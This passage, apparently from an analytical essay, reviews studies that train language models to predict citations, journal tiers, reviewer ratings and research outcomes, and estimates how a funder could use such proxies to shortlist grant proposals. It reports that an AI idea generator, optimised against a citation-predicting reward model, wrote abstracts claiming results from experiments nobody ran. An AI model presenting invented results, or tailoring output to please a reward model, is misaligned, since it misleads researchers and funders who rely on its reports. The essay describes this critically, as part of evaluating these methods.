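Two further tests checked whether the model was just recognising famous authors or popular topics. In one, both papers in each of 541 pairs were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In the other, the two papers in each of 245 pairs had titles and abstracts that were closely similar in content. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across the two tests and two model sizes, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points in the main test. So fame and topic may explain some of what the model learned, but probably not most of it. Neither test removed results from the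 abstracts.

### Training an idea generator on the predictions

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of Scientific Judge, with 4 billion parameters, as the reward model for an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes titles and abstracts for eight possible follow-ups. Scientific Judge compares all 28 pairs of these ideas, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins.

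Three general-purpose language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) evaluated the generator by voting between its ideas and those of the same model before training. The trained version with 30 billion parameters won 81.5 percent of 200 contests, and 83.0 percent when the starting papers came from later months than the training papers. It also won 61.0 percent against GPT-5.2 and 58.5 percent against GLM-5, but 43.0 percent against Gemini 3 Pro.

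These win rates don't show that the ideas are good. The voters, like the reward model, judged which of two papers would have more citations, and ideas optimized to look citable to one language model will probably look citable to three others. The citation data also may not have been the main cause of the wins. When Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with the same model before its citation training, the generator still won 73.0 percent of contests.

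The ideas also came with invented results. One starting paper argued that a common way of training models to reason mostly strengthens what they can already do. Scientific Thinker proposed rewarding the model for exploring uncertain answers, and its abstract reported that this recovered correct answers that were previously out of reach, though nobody had run the experiment. All three voters preferred the idea to the untrained model's proposal, which also reported invented successes, and Gemini 3 Pro called it "better-branded". The neutral rewriting that Gu and colleagues used would not make such results real.

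Tong and colleagues defend the voting by noting that the three models together picked the more cited paper in 84.4 percent of pairs from their benchmark. That shows the models can compare published abstracts that report real results and differ widely in citations. In tests by Baig and colleagues, language models did much worse at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally and suggest carrying some of them out. Such tests matter because, in an earlier experiment that *IdeaTaste* cites, experts at first rated language models' ideas above researchers' own, but the advantage shrank once people carried the ideas out.

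### Learning from where papers were published

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that citations are the wrong label because they accumulate over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to reviewers when they decide. Gong and colleagues instead trained on editorial decisions, labelling each paper by the prestige of the journal that accepted it.

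They worked in eight social sciences, where experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal's name. They then trained language models to predict the tier from the pitch, using about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field. One of the models cost about $10 per field to train. On articles published after June 2025, the best model for each field chose the exact tier 55.0 percent (public administration) to 85.5 percent (psychology) of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

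In management, they also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the same pitches.

| Who or what judged the management pitches | Exact tier correct |
|---|---|
| Eleven general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |
| One expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The test rewards knowing where one tier ends and the next begins as well as good taste, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the model has better taste than the editors. The experts barely agreed on exact tiers but agreed moderately on which pitches were better. The general-purpose models also had trouble separating the tiers. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, put 87 percent of the pitches in one tier. Most of the trained model's advantage disappeared when Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier.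 The general-purpose GPT-5.2 was right 78.7 percent of the time, and their trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3 percent of the time.

The trained models may also have learned which topics each journal publishes. The management articles came from only 19 journals, and a model that recognises a journal's usual topics can infer its tier without judging the idea. Gong and colleagues reply that models without this training scored close to chance, although their earlier training data probably covered journal prestige. This reply is weak, because the additional training could have taught the models to connect topics with tiers. Models trained on management also did poorly in the other seven fields, where the best averaged 37.9 percent. A test on journals absent from the training data would help to show whether the models are judging ideas or recognising topics.

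Some of what the models learned depended on the format. When Gong and colleagues cut the management pitches down to short statements of the idea, with much less theory and discussion of contributions, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent for the small GPT-4.1-nano, but only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent for the larger GPT-4.1. A funder's proposals will not look like either format, so a small model that does well on pitches could fail on proposals.

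Editorial standards also change. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the recent articles, while one trained on newer papers scored 58.3 percent, though the first model also had fewer training examples. It labelled about 50 percent too many pitches as exceptional, which is consistent with rising competition for the top journals.

The most useful finding for a funder may be that the trained models were more accurate when they were more confident. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6 percent of the time on average. But they were predicting only the journal's tier, and Gong and colleagues warn that such models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

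### Do citations express a community's verdict?

Tong and colleagues support their use of citations with David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But a citation count gives equal weight to everyone who publishes, and people cite papers for many reasons besides admiration. In one of their examples, Scientific Judge correctly predicted that the paper introducing Open3D, a software library for 3D data, would get more citations than a paper on a new method for one task. Researchers who use a library usually cite it, so a high citation count is good evidence that the library is useful, but weak evidence about which project needed better scientific judgement.

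Recognition can also come late. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over an unlimited future, but their labels use the citations it has so far. Suppose paper A gets 40 citations in its first year and half as many each year after that, while paper B gets 4 in its first year and four more each year than the year before. After one year, A leads by 36 citations, which is wide enough for their main test. B overtakes it in the sixth year, 84 to 79, and its lead keeps growing. A model trained on first-year counts would learn to score A higher. The problem is worst for recent papers, which are the most relevant to current proposals, because the older papers in the training data have had a decade or more to catch up. The counts for the 2025 test papers date from July 2026, so some of those papers had been out for only seven months. Tong and colleagues list delayed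 recognition among their limitations.

The effect of fashion is harder to remove. Scientific Judge correctly ranked a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, above a paper with machine-checked proofs about the learning of trajectories. Its stated reason was that the first topic was trending and the second was niche. Its stated reasons for ranking Google's Gemini 2.5 report above a paper on a tool for extracting information from text included the Gemini report's "brand power". A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but these are sensible reasons for predicting citations and bad ones for choosing grants, since a funder may want to support a topic because few people work on it.

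Tong and colleagues also report that their model predicts which of two papers gets more attention online, with 86.3 percent accuracy when the gap in attention is large. They present this as evidence that the model's judgement generalises, but it could equally mean that the model has partly learned to predict attention.

Citations contain some information about quality. Work that nobody uses has usually achieved less than work that thousands of people build on, and a model that can tell the two apart might help remove the weakest proposals. Citations are much less useful near a funding cut-off, where differences in quality are small and fashion can easily outweigh them.

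### From a paper's abstract to a proposal

An abstract describes work that succeeded well enough to be written up, and it usually reports the results, which a proposal can't do. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project from December 2025, tested how well language models judge research ideas without seeing the results. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by citation velocity, the rate at which they gained citations over their first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the project turned their choices into a second ranking with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The score is the correlation between this ranking and the citation ranking.

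Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did about as badly as weaker open models. Telling them that citation velocity was the only goal did not help. Neither did giving them a longer summary of the methods for the 25 papers with suitable full texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the whole introduction and methods sections, but those sections often discuss the results.

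The project concludes that these models did not have superhuman taste, but it does not say they were worse than people, partly because *TastyBench* questions whether citations are a good measure. That caution is right, because a real correlation of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed with 38 papers. The papers all had at least 20 citations and covered one narrow subject, which makes them harder to rank than Tong and colleagues' widely separated pairs. The models are also about a year old.

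Training seems to help when the results are missing. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise Tong and colleagues' method as sensitive to the wording of results in abstracts and the popularity of topics. They used a language model to extract the research goal and idea, but not the findings, from computer science papers, and sorted the papers into five groups by citations per year. A reward model trained on about 35,000 papers put 48.0 percent of new ones in the right group, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 without this training and about 20 percent for guessing.

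That is a large gain, but it doesn't fully answer their own criticism. Each goal in the data comes with only the idea its paper pursued, so the data never includes both a good and a bad way to reach the same goal. The five groups also cover all of computer science, so the model could do well by recognising popular topics. Removing the findings still leaves hindsight in the descriptions, because the researchers already knew what had worked when they described their idea.

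Published papers also leave out most failures. If a project runs out of money, can't recruit participants or finds nothing, it often produces no paper, so it has neither citations nor a journal tier. A model trained on published work therefore has few chances to learn which plans are infeasible, and Tong and colleagues leave feasibility to future research. Funders have some of the missing evidence in the final reports on failed projects.

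## Testing what a trained proxy captures and misses

A model trained on ratings, citations or journal decisions will score any proposal, including kinds for which its training data provides no useful information. Before relying on the scores, an organisation can compare them with four things, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest: ratings of other proposals by the reviewer whose ratings trained the model, another reviewer's ratings, ratings of an unfamiliar kind of proposal, and how the research turned out. The stronger tests generally cost more, so it is tempting to stop early.

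### Agreement with the same reviewer, then with another

*Held-out agreement* is how often a proxy matches judgements that weren't used to train or choose it. High agreement with the reviewer whose ratings trained the model, such as the 77 to 80 percent that the *TIGER* reward models reached with two researchers, shows that the reviewer's ratings follow a pattern and that the model has learned some of it. That pattern could be good judgement or just a fondness for detail, so the model should at least beat crude rules such as picking the longer proposal. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers compared proposals that 24 AI systems had written from the same background reading. When the two systems were about equally strong, the researchers preferred the longer proposal 53 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the criterion, so a model that agrees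 with them 58 percent of the time may have learned little more than to pick the longer one.

A small test set measures a model's accuracy imprecisely, even if it yields many pairs of proposals. If the hypothetical funder holds back 40 of its 240 readings, it can form 780 pairs. But each proposal appears in 39 of them, so they are only about as informative as 80 pairs with no proposals in common. A model that guessed could easily rank 39 to 61 percent of the pairs correctly.

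A model's agreement with a reviewer it wasn't trained on is better evidence, because it can't come from the training reviewer's personal habits. If the model agrees with the second reviewer as often as the two reviewers agree with each other, it predicts their shared opinion as well as a single mark from either of them. But reviewers can share a bias, and a model that has learned it will also pass this test.

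Chen and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose models as judges of the same comparisons. Gemini 3 Pro did best, matching the experts on overall quality 72.6 percent of the time, with half credit for ties. They conclude that such models cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. But when at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8 percent of the time, so at face value Gemini matched an expert better than another expert did.

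That comparison probably makes Gemini look better than it is. Krippendorff's alpha for the same votes was 0.61, which seems too high for 56.8 percent agreement unless that figure counts a tie against a win as a complete disagreement. Counting it as half an agreement would put the experts' agreement at roughly 75 percent, and Gemini would then be slightly worse than a second expert.

Feasibility is a clearer weakness. Gemini matched the experts on it only 64.6 percent of the time, and three of the 14 models got above 60 percent. Noise in the experts' votes can't explain much of this, since they agreed about feasibility almost as much as about overall quality (alphas of 0.59 and 0.61). The models seem to miss problems that experts can see in a plan.

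A ranking of AI systems can be stable even if the individual votes behind it are unreliable. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ranking using random halves of the experts, it hardly changed. Each system had taken part in more than 400 comparisons, so the errors in individual votes mostly averaged out. Similarly, a proxy could be good at telling which of two systems writes better proposals on average but bad at choosing between two proposals from the same system.

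### Unfamiliar kinds of proposal

Models trained on citations and journal decisions did much worse in fields outside their training data. Switching between human and language-model authors can also affect performance, because the two propose different kinds of research.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, extracted the ideas behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of closely related earlier papers and asked for new ideas. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the gap they addressed and the method they used. Only 12.1 percent of the human ideas were mainly about connecting separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the models' ideas. Extended reasoning widened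 the gap for the small model Qwen3-8B, raising its share from 49.7 to 71.1 percent.

Replacing part of an existing method was the main move in 9.1 percent of the human ideas, but in only 0.9 percent of those from the two models that the researchers examined more closely. At those rates, a reward model trained on 200 machine-written proposals would have about two examples of this kind, compared with about 18 in 200 human proposals. It could score similar machine-written proposals well and still have almost no basis for scoring human proposals that replace part of a method. *TIGER* trained its reward models only on machine-written ideas, and the main *TASTE* benchmark also contains only machine-written ideas.

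The difference may be smaller for real applications. The human ideas were extracted from finished papers, with instructions to include each paper's key insight and how it departed from earlier work. Applicants who haven't done the research yet probably more often write vague plans to combine things. Still, the difference is large enough that a funder should check for it.

The funder can test how well the model handles unfamiliar proposals by leaving one kind out of training, such as one field, the most recent call or everything written by people, and then testing the model on it. A large drop in accuracy shows where not to use the model. A small drop suggests that the model can still predict reviewers' judgements of that kind of proposal, but it is not evidence that those judgements are right.

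### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Testing whether reviewers favour ideas that work requires trying the ideas, including ones the reviewers disliked. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this on a small scale.

It followed a 2024 study by the same three researchers. They had collected ideas from 49 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and generated others with a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another 79 experts scored the ideas without knowing their source and, on average, rated the AI ideas as more novel. The study could not show whether the ideas would work.

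In the follow-up, each of 43 researchers carried out one idea, assigned at random from the topics they preferred. Nineteen were given a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their work as a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and code. Each project received four or five reviews.

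| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas led on every measure before the projects were carried out, but fell behind on all of them afterwards. With so few projects, the final differences between the groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is much harder to explain by chance. A model trained on the earlier scores could have learned to rate AI ideas higher. Its ratings could have matched those of new reviewers and still favoured the group that ended up behind.

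The early scores also did little to identify the better ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.02 and 0.17, respectively. The reviewers may still have had some foresight, because with 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Noise in the scores also lowers the correlation. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

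The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the actual results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers liked one AI idea partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who ran the project used an LLM judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but Si and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they excluded those six. Another AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist, which a quick check could have revealed.

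All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could test them within three months. The researchers testing human ideas spent about 19 hours longer on them than those testing AI ideas, which may have helped the human ideas. Si and colleagues also excluded a project because its idea was too vague to carry out as written, although vagueness is a fault a good reviewer should catch. The final scores are still opinions, even though the reviewers had seen the results.

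### Can a model predict which idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used outcomes that don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. They took pairs of methods that a single paper had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training. The method that did better on more benchmarks counted as the winner. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and removed the results from the method descriptions.

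Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from older papers and added a system that searched for related papers published before June 2024. The trained model picked the winner in 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with 51.9 percent for GPT-4.1 with the same search system but no extra training. As in the citation tests, an answer counted only if the model was right with the pair shown in both orders, so random answers would score 25 percent. The untrained models did better than that, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. Some of the gain from training probably came from answering more consistently across the two orders.

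Twenty-five NLP experts also predicted the winners of 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the system's lead could plausibly be due to chance.

The stronger finding is that the experts seemed to know little. They sided with the majority 75.1 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people voting by coin toss would side with the majority about 69 percent of the time. A model trained to copy the experts' predictions on this task would therefore have had little to learn.

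Wen and colleagues tested whether the trained system relied on superficial clues. Its accuracy held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They also had an LLM suggest features that the system might favour, such as more complex mathematics, and kept 289 that were common enough to test. On average, the system was right 81.3 percent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5 percent otherwise. It may therefore have favoured such features somewhat, but it did not depend on them. A funder with a model trained on ratings can run the same test on its own held-out proposals.

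The system did less well on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. The ideas apparently came from the projects in Si and colleagues' study. The system was right 21 times (63.6 percent), and coin tosses would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Always betting against the new idea would have done as well if the new idea had lost 21 of the comparisons, so a fair test should include that rule.

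*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with this kind of training predict at least as well as leading general-purpose models. The outcomes it uses cover only NLP and come from Papers with Code, a site that recorded which methods did best on which benchmarks. The researchers suggest using such models to shortlist ideas but have not yet measured how well that would work.

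A model that passes an outcome test has learned something besides reviewers' opinions. But beating another method on a benchmark is a narrow success, since a method can win every comparison and still address a problem nobody needed to solve. Predicting which method will win is most useful when the funder has already decided which problem matters.

### Research whose results cannot settle its value

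Some AI safety research does have measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI agents on ten known failures, using public benchmarks and automated audits, and compared them with 28 people who had published on the relevant failure. But the researchers caution that their findings may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

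*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research contains many *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is predicting from tests in safe conditions how an advanced AI would behave when it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely check such a prediction by giving a possibly dangerous system the chance to do that harm.

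If their argument is right, agreement with reviewers is not enough for such research, however many reviewers agree. One of their examples is the aether, a medium that many nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. A model trained on those physicists' ratings could have agreed with their colleagues while favouring proposals based on a medium that does not exist. Later experiments and theory corrected that mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that an error in alignment research could go uncorrected until someone had deployed a dangerous system.

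People remember experts' famous mistakes better than the times when experts were right early, so those mistakes don't show how often expert judgement fails. But even an occasional error will pass every test of agreement if most reviewers share it.

One response is to evaluate the arguments for a conclusion instead of the conclusion, because people who disagree about a position can often still agree that an objection to it misses the point. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. They rated how central each critique's target was to the position, how much the critique weakened it, and whether the critique was correct and clear, then gave the critique an overall mark.

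One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the raters scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the "ought" enters with the claim that all of her beliefs are true.

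Cooper and colleagues measured how often models ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to errors where the human marks were further apart. GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models they tested, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. If random answers were wrong half the time, GPT-5's weighted error rate was about 23 percent. Extended reasoning made little difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

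The figures mostly measure agreement with one person, since Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. She also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from the strongest models' ratings, which might have moved some of hers closer to theirs. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well by identifying who wrote a critique, because the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong and the machine-written ones were disproportionately weak. A funder would have the same problem if it built a test from good human proposals and bad machine-written ones.

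The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating the output of AI research from evaluating the process that produced it. When nobody can check an output directly, confidence in it has to come largely from understanding the process. For a trained proxy, that requires finding out what changes its scores. The score should fall if someone removes the control group from a plan that needs one, and stay about the same if someone rewrites the plan in plainer English without changing its content. The famous laboratory names were a test of this sort. Such edits are useful for conceptual research because reviewers need only agree on whether the change matters, not on how good the proposal is, but they can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

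### What a rating leaves out

A mark of 2 out of 5 doesn't record the reviewer's reasons. She may have found the question dull, or liked it but noticed a missing control group, which the applicant could easily add. A model can infer some reasons from a large number of ratings, but written explanations and separate marks for each criterion give them directly. More of this data would probably help, if the explanations state the reviewers' real reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce its own explanations before predicting a winner, its accuracy was about 48 percent, compared with 77 percent when trained on outcomes alone. Explanations from experts might work better.

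Reviewers also use private knowledge of people and facilities. One might know that the only person in a laboratory who can run a certain experiment is about to leave. Chen, Zhao and Cohan acknowledge a similar gap in their comparison, since real researchers draw on tacit expertise, failed attempts and collaborations that a list of related papers doesn't contain. More ratings of the same text can't supply this knowledge, and might teach the model a poor substitute, such as trusting applicants from wealthy universities. A funder could add staff lists, equipment records and reports on earlier projects to the model's input, but some of what reviewers know is confidential or too unreliable to write down. The funder could test how much this knowledge matters by removing applicants' names from a random half of the proposals. If the model's scores match reviewers' marks much more closely on that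 half, reviewers' knowledge of the applicants probably affects their marks.

Ratings of single proposals also leave out how each would fit with the rest of a portfolio. Suppose proposals A and B each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, but both depend on the same untested assumption and would succeed or fail together. Proposal C has a 25 percent chance, independent of the other two. A reviewer who rates them one at a time will put C last. Yet funding A and B gives a 30 percent chance that at least one succeeds, while funding A and C gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.75, or 47.5 percent.

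The problem may be worse for machine-written proposals. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that ideas from two different models, given the same earlier papers, resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that people find hard to supervise, so reviewers' judgements may not be reliable here either. Collecting more ratings of single proposals won't help, but the funder could ask reviewers to choose the best five proposals from a set of 20 and train a model on their choices. These judgements would go out of date as the funder's portfolio changed.

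Finally, a rating records an opinion that may change. When Cooper and colleagues' raters disagreed widely, they discussed the critique, and anyone who had missed something could add a new rating with a comment. The dataset keeps the original too. If a funder also kept both ratings, a model could learn which first impressions tend not to last. The easiest way to collect such data is to ask for a second mark after a short discussion. Twelve-hour verdicts would be more informative, but the hypothetical funder's reviewers have time for only ten of them. Old ratings also can't show how a reviewer would respond to a later discovery, so the funder would need to ask her again.

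## Shortlisting with a proxy and spending the experts' hours

A proxy that makes too many mistakes to decide which proposals get grants can still help choose which ones senior reviewers should read. Using a proxy only in this way is called *shortlisting*. A calculation shows how much this could help the hypothetical funder, which has 1,000 proposals, 50 grants and enough reviewer time for 240 readings.

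### What selection gains

Suppose a funder ranks proposals by a score and funds the top share p. If scores and true values follow normal distributions, the funded proposals' average true value, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is:

gain = r × φ(z)/p

Here r is the score's validity, z is the cut-off that leaves a share p of the scores above it, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The ratio φ(z)/p, called the selection intensity, is the average score of the chosen proposals. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) uses a version of this formula to study how assessment errors affect the people or projects selected.

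This example assumes that a senior reviewer's score has a correlation of 0.5 with true value. If the reviewers could read all 1,000 proposals, they would choose the 50 that scored highest, so p would be 0.05, z would be 1.645 and the intensity would be 2.06. The gain would be 0.5 × 2.06 = 1.03. If they instead read a random 240 and chose the 50 that scored highest, p would be 0.208, the intensity would be 1.38 and the gain would be 0.69.

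Now add a proxy whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the reviewers' scores and contain no other information about value. Its validity is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so it would gain 0.30 × 2.06 = 0.62 by choosing the 50 grants alone. Shortlisting takes four steps to work out:

1. The proxy picks the top 24 percent, for which z is 0.706 and the intensity is 1.295. The reviewers' scores for these proposals will average 0.6 × 1.295 = 0.78 above the mean.
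2. The shortlisted proposals are more alike than the full set. Selection reduces the variance of the proxy's scores by a fraction 1.295 × (1.295 − 0.706) = 0.763, and the variance of the reviewers' scores by 0.6² × 0.763 = 0.275. The remaining variance is 0.725, a standard deviation of 0.85.
3. The reviewers choose the best 50 of the 240, which adds 1.377 × 0.85 = 1.17.
4. The chosen proposals' scores therefore average 1.95 above the mean, and multiplying by the validity of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.97.

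Step 3 treats the shortlisted proposals' scores as normally distributed, although selection has skewed them slightly. Without this approximation, the gain is about 0.98. The table repeats the calculation for shortlists of other sizes and for a weaker proxy.

| Method | Senior hours | Gain if the proxy's correlation is 0.6 | Gain if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors read all 1,000 | 500 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
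| Proxy picks 500, seniors choose 50 | 250 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Proxy picks 240, seniors choose 50 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Proxy picks 100, seniors choose 50 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Seniors read a random 240 | 120 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Proxy chooses 50 alone | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

With the weaker proxy, shortlisting still achieves 83 percent of the gain from reading every proposal, while using the proxy alone achieves 30 percent. Shortlisting does better because a reviewer spends half an hour on each bad proposal that the proxy selects and rejects it, whereas using the proxy alone means funding it.

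Wrongly excluding a good proposal is harder to fix, and the weaker proxy often does this. Its shortlist would contain only about 23 of the 50 proposals that the reviewers would have chosen from the full set, compared with 37 for the stronger proxy and 12 for a random draw. The average value of the grants falls by much less because the replacements are also good, but that doesn't help the 27 or so applicants left out, or a funder hoping for one exceptional project.

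### How far to trust the gains

Several of these assumptions favour the proxy. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.36, a correlation of 0.6 is the most a perfect proxy could reach. The table also doesn't count the time reviewers must have spent in earlier rounds producing ratings to train the proxy. And it assumes that, among proposals the reviewers would score equally, the proxy's errors are unrelated to value. If the proxy marks down unconventional work, and some of that work is unusually valuable, the shortlist will lose more than the table suggests. The normal distribution understates this problem, because a few projects often account for much of the value of research.

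The calculation puts the proxy at a strong disadvantage by assuming that it doesn't filter out errors in the reviewers' scores. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they were modelled on by filtering out such errors. Suppose 64 percent of the variance in a single reading is random error and the proxy predicts only the stable part. A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 would then have a validity of 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.36 = 0.42. Selecting with the proxy alone would gain 0.86, and shortlisting with it would gain about 1.12, which is more than the reviewers would gain by reading everything once. Shortlisting therefore gains more than the proxy alone under either assumption, but how much more depends on how much of what the proxy misses is noise.

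The lower correlation is closer to what an untrained model achieves on real applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied instructions. Its average score had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.19 with a single reviewer's. Two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24, so the model predicted a reviewer's score only a little worse than another reviewer did.

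The model did much worse with members of the final panels, with a correlation of 0.14 for a single member, compared with 0.38 between members. Panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably raised their agreement with each other, and they assessed only applications that had survived the first stage. The model read just two sections of each application, and the six models are neither large nor recent, so a better one might change this result. But even with a correlation of 0.19, using the model to shortlist would raise the hypothetical funder's gain from 0.69 to 0.80, while selecting by the model alone would give a gain of only 0.20.

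### Where to set the cut

The funder should usually shortlist as many proposals as its reviewers can read properly. Spending hours on a longer shortlist helps most when the proxy is weak. Extending it from 100 to 240 proposals adds 0.21 to the gain with the weaker proxy and 0.11 with the stronger one.

Fixing the number of proposals is also safer than fixing a pass mark. All the models that Thelwall and colleagues tested gave higher average scores than the human reviewers, and nearly all spread their scores less, so a human pass mark could let almost everything through. Lu and Smits show that when a funder selects a fixed share of proposals, reducing the error in its assessments never lowers the average value of the selected group, whatever the distributions. With a fixed pass mark, a noisier assessment can raise that average, because it throws out proposals that are only just good enough.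 If errors are normal and unrelated to value, this can happen when an error-free assessment would pass more than about 80 percent of proposals. A funder whose pass mark rejects only the weakest tenth could therefore switch to a worse proxy, see the surviving proposals improve on average, and wrongly conclude that the new proxy was better.

The number of good proposals rejected is a better guide. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking whether 959 proposals fitted an Indian government funding call. A committee had selected 323 of them for expert review. An LLM with strict exclusion rules missed 175 of those, while a list of keywords written for the call missed 68.

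This difference looks smaller in overall accuracy, which was 72 percent for the LLM and 81 percent for the keywords, because both methods rejected most of the proposals that the committee rejected. The LLM also passed only 244 proposals, compared with 370 for the keywords, so it was bound to miss more. Letting both pass the same number would have been a fairer test. But the result still shows a problem with yes-or-no instructions, which gave the funder no control over how many proposals the LLM would reject. Ranking the proposals and cutting at a chosen number avoids this.

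### The "la Caixa" pilot

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used a proxy to reject proposals in a real funding call. Its biomedical programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and for most of its history has funded about 5 percent or fewer. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Foundation trained three language models on the full text of past proposals and their peer review scores. Each model sorts new proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models place it in the bottom class.

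Two experienced reviewers then look briefly at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to full peer review. The Foundation tells them that wrongly removing a proposal is a worse mistake than letting a weak one through.

In 2022, the Foundation ran the system alongside its normal process without acting on the results, so every proposal still got a full review. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the reviewers chose to keep 30 of those, so 86 would have been removed. One of the 86 won a grant. At a success rate of 5 percent, 116 proposals picked at random would have included about six winners, so the models were better than chance at finding weak proposals.

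The human check did less well. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interview stage, and both reviewers had agreed to remove the eventual winner. The Foundation had also shown them 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged. The reviewers marked one of these for removal, and it won a grant too. Both winners were very different from the projects that usually succeed in the programme.

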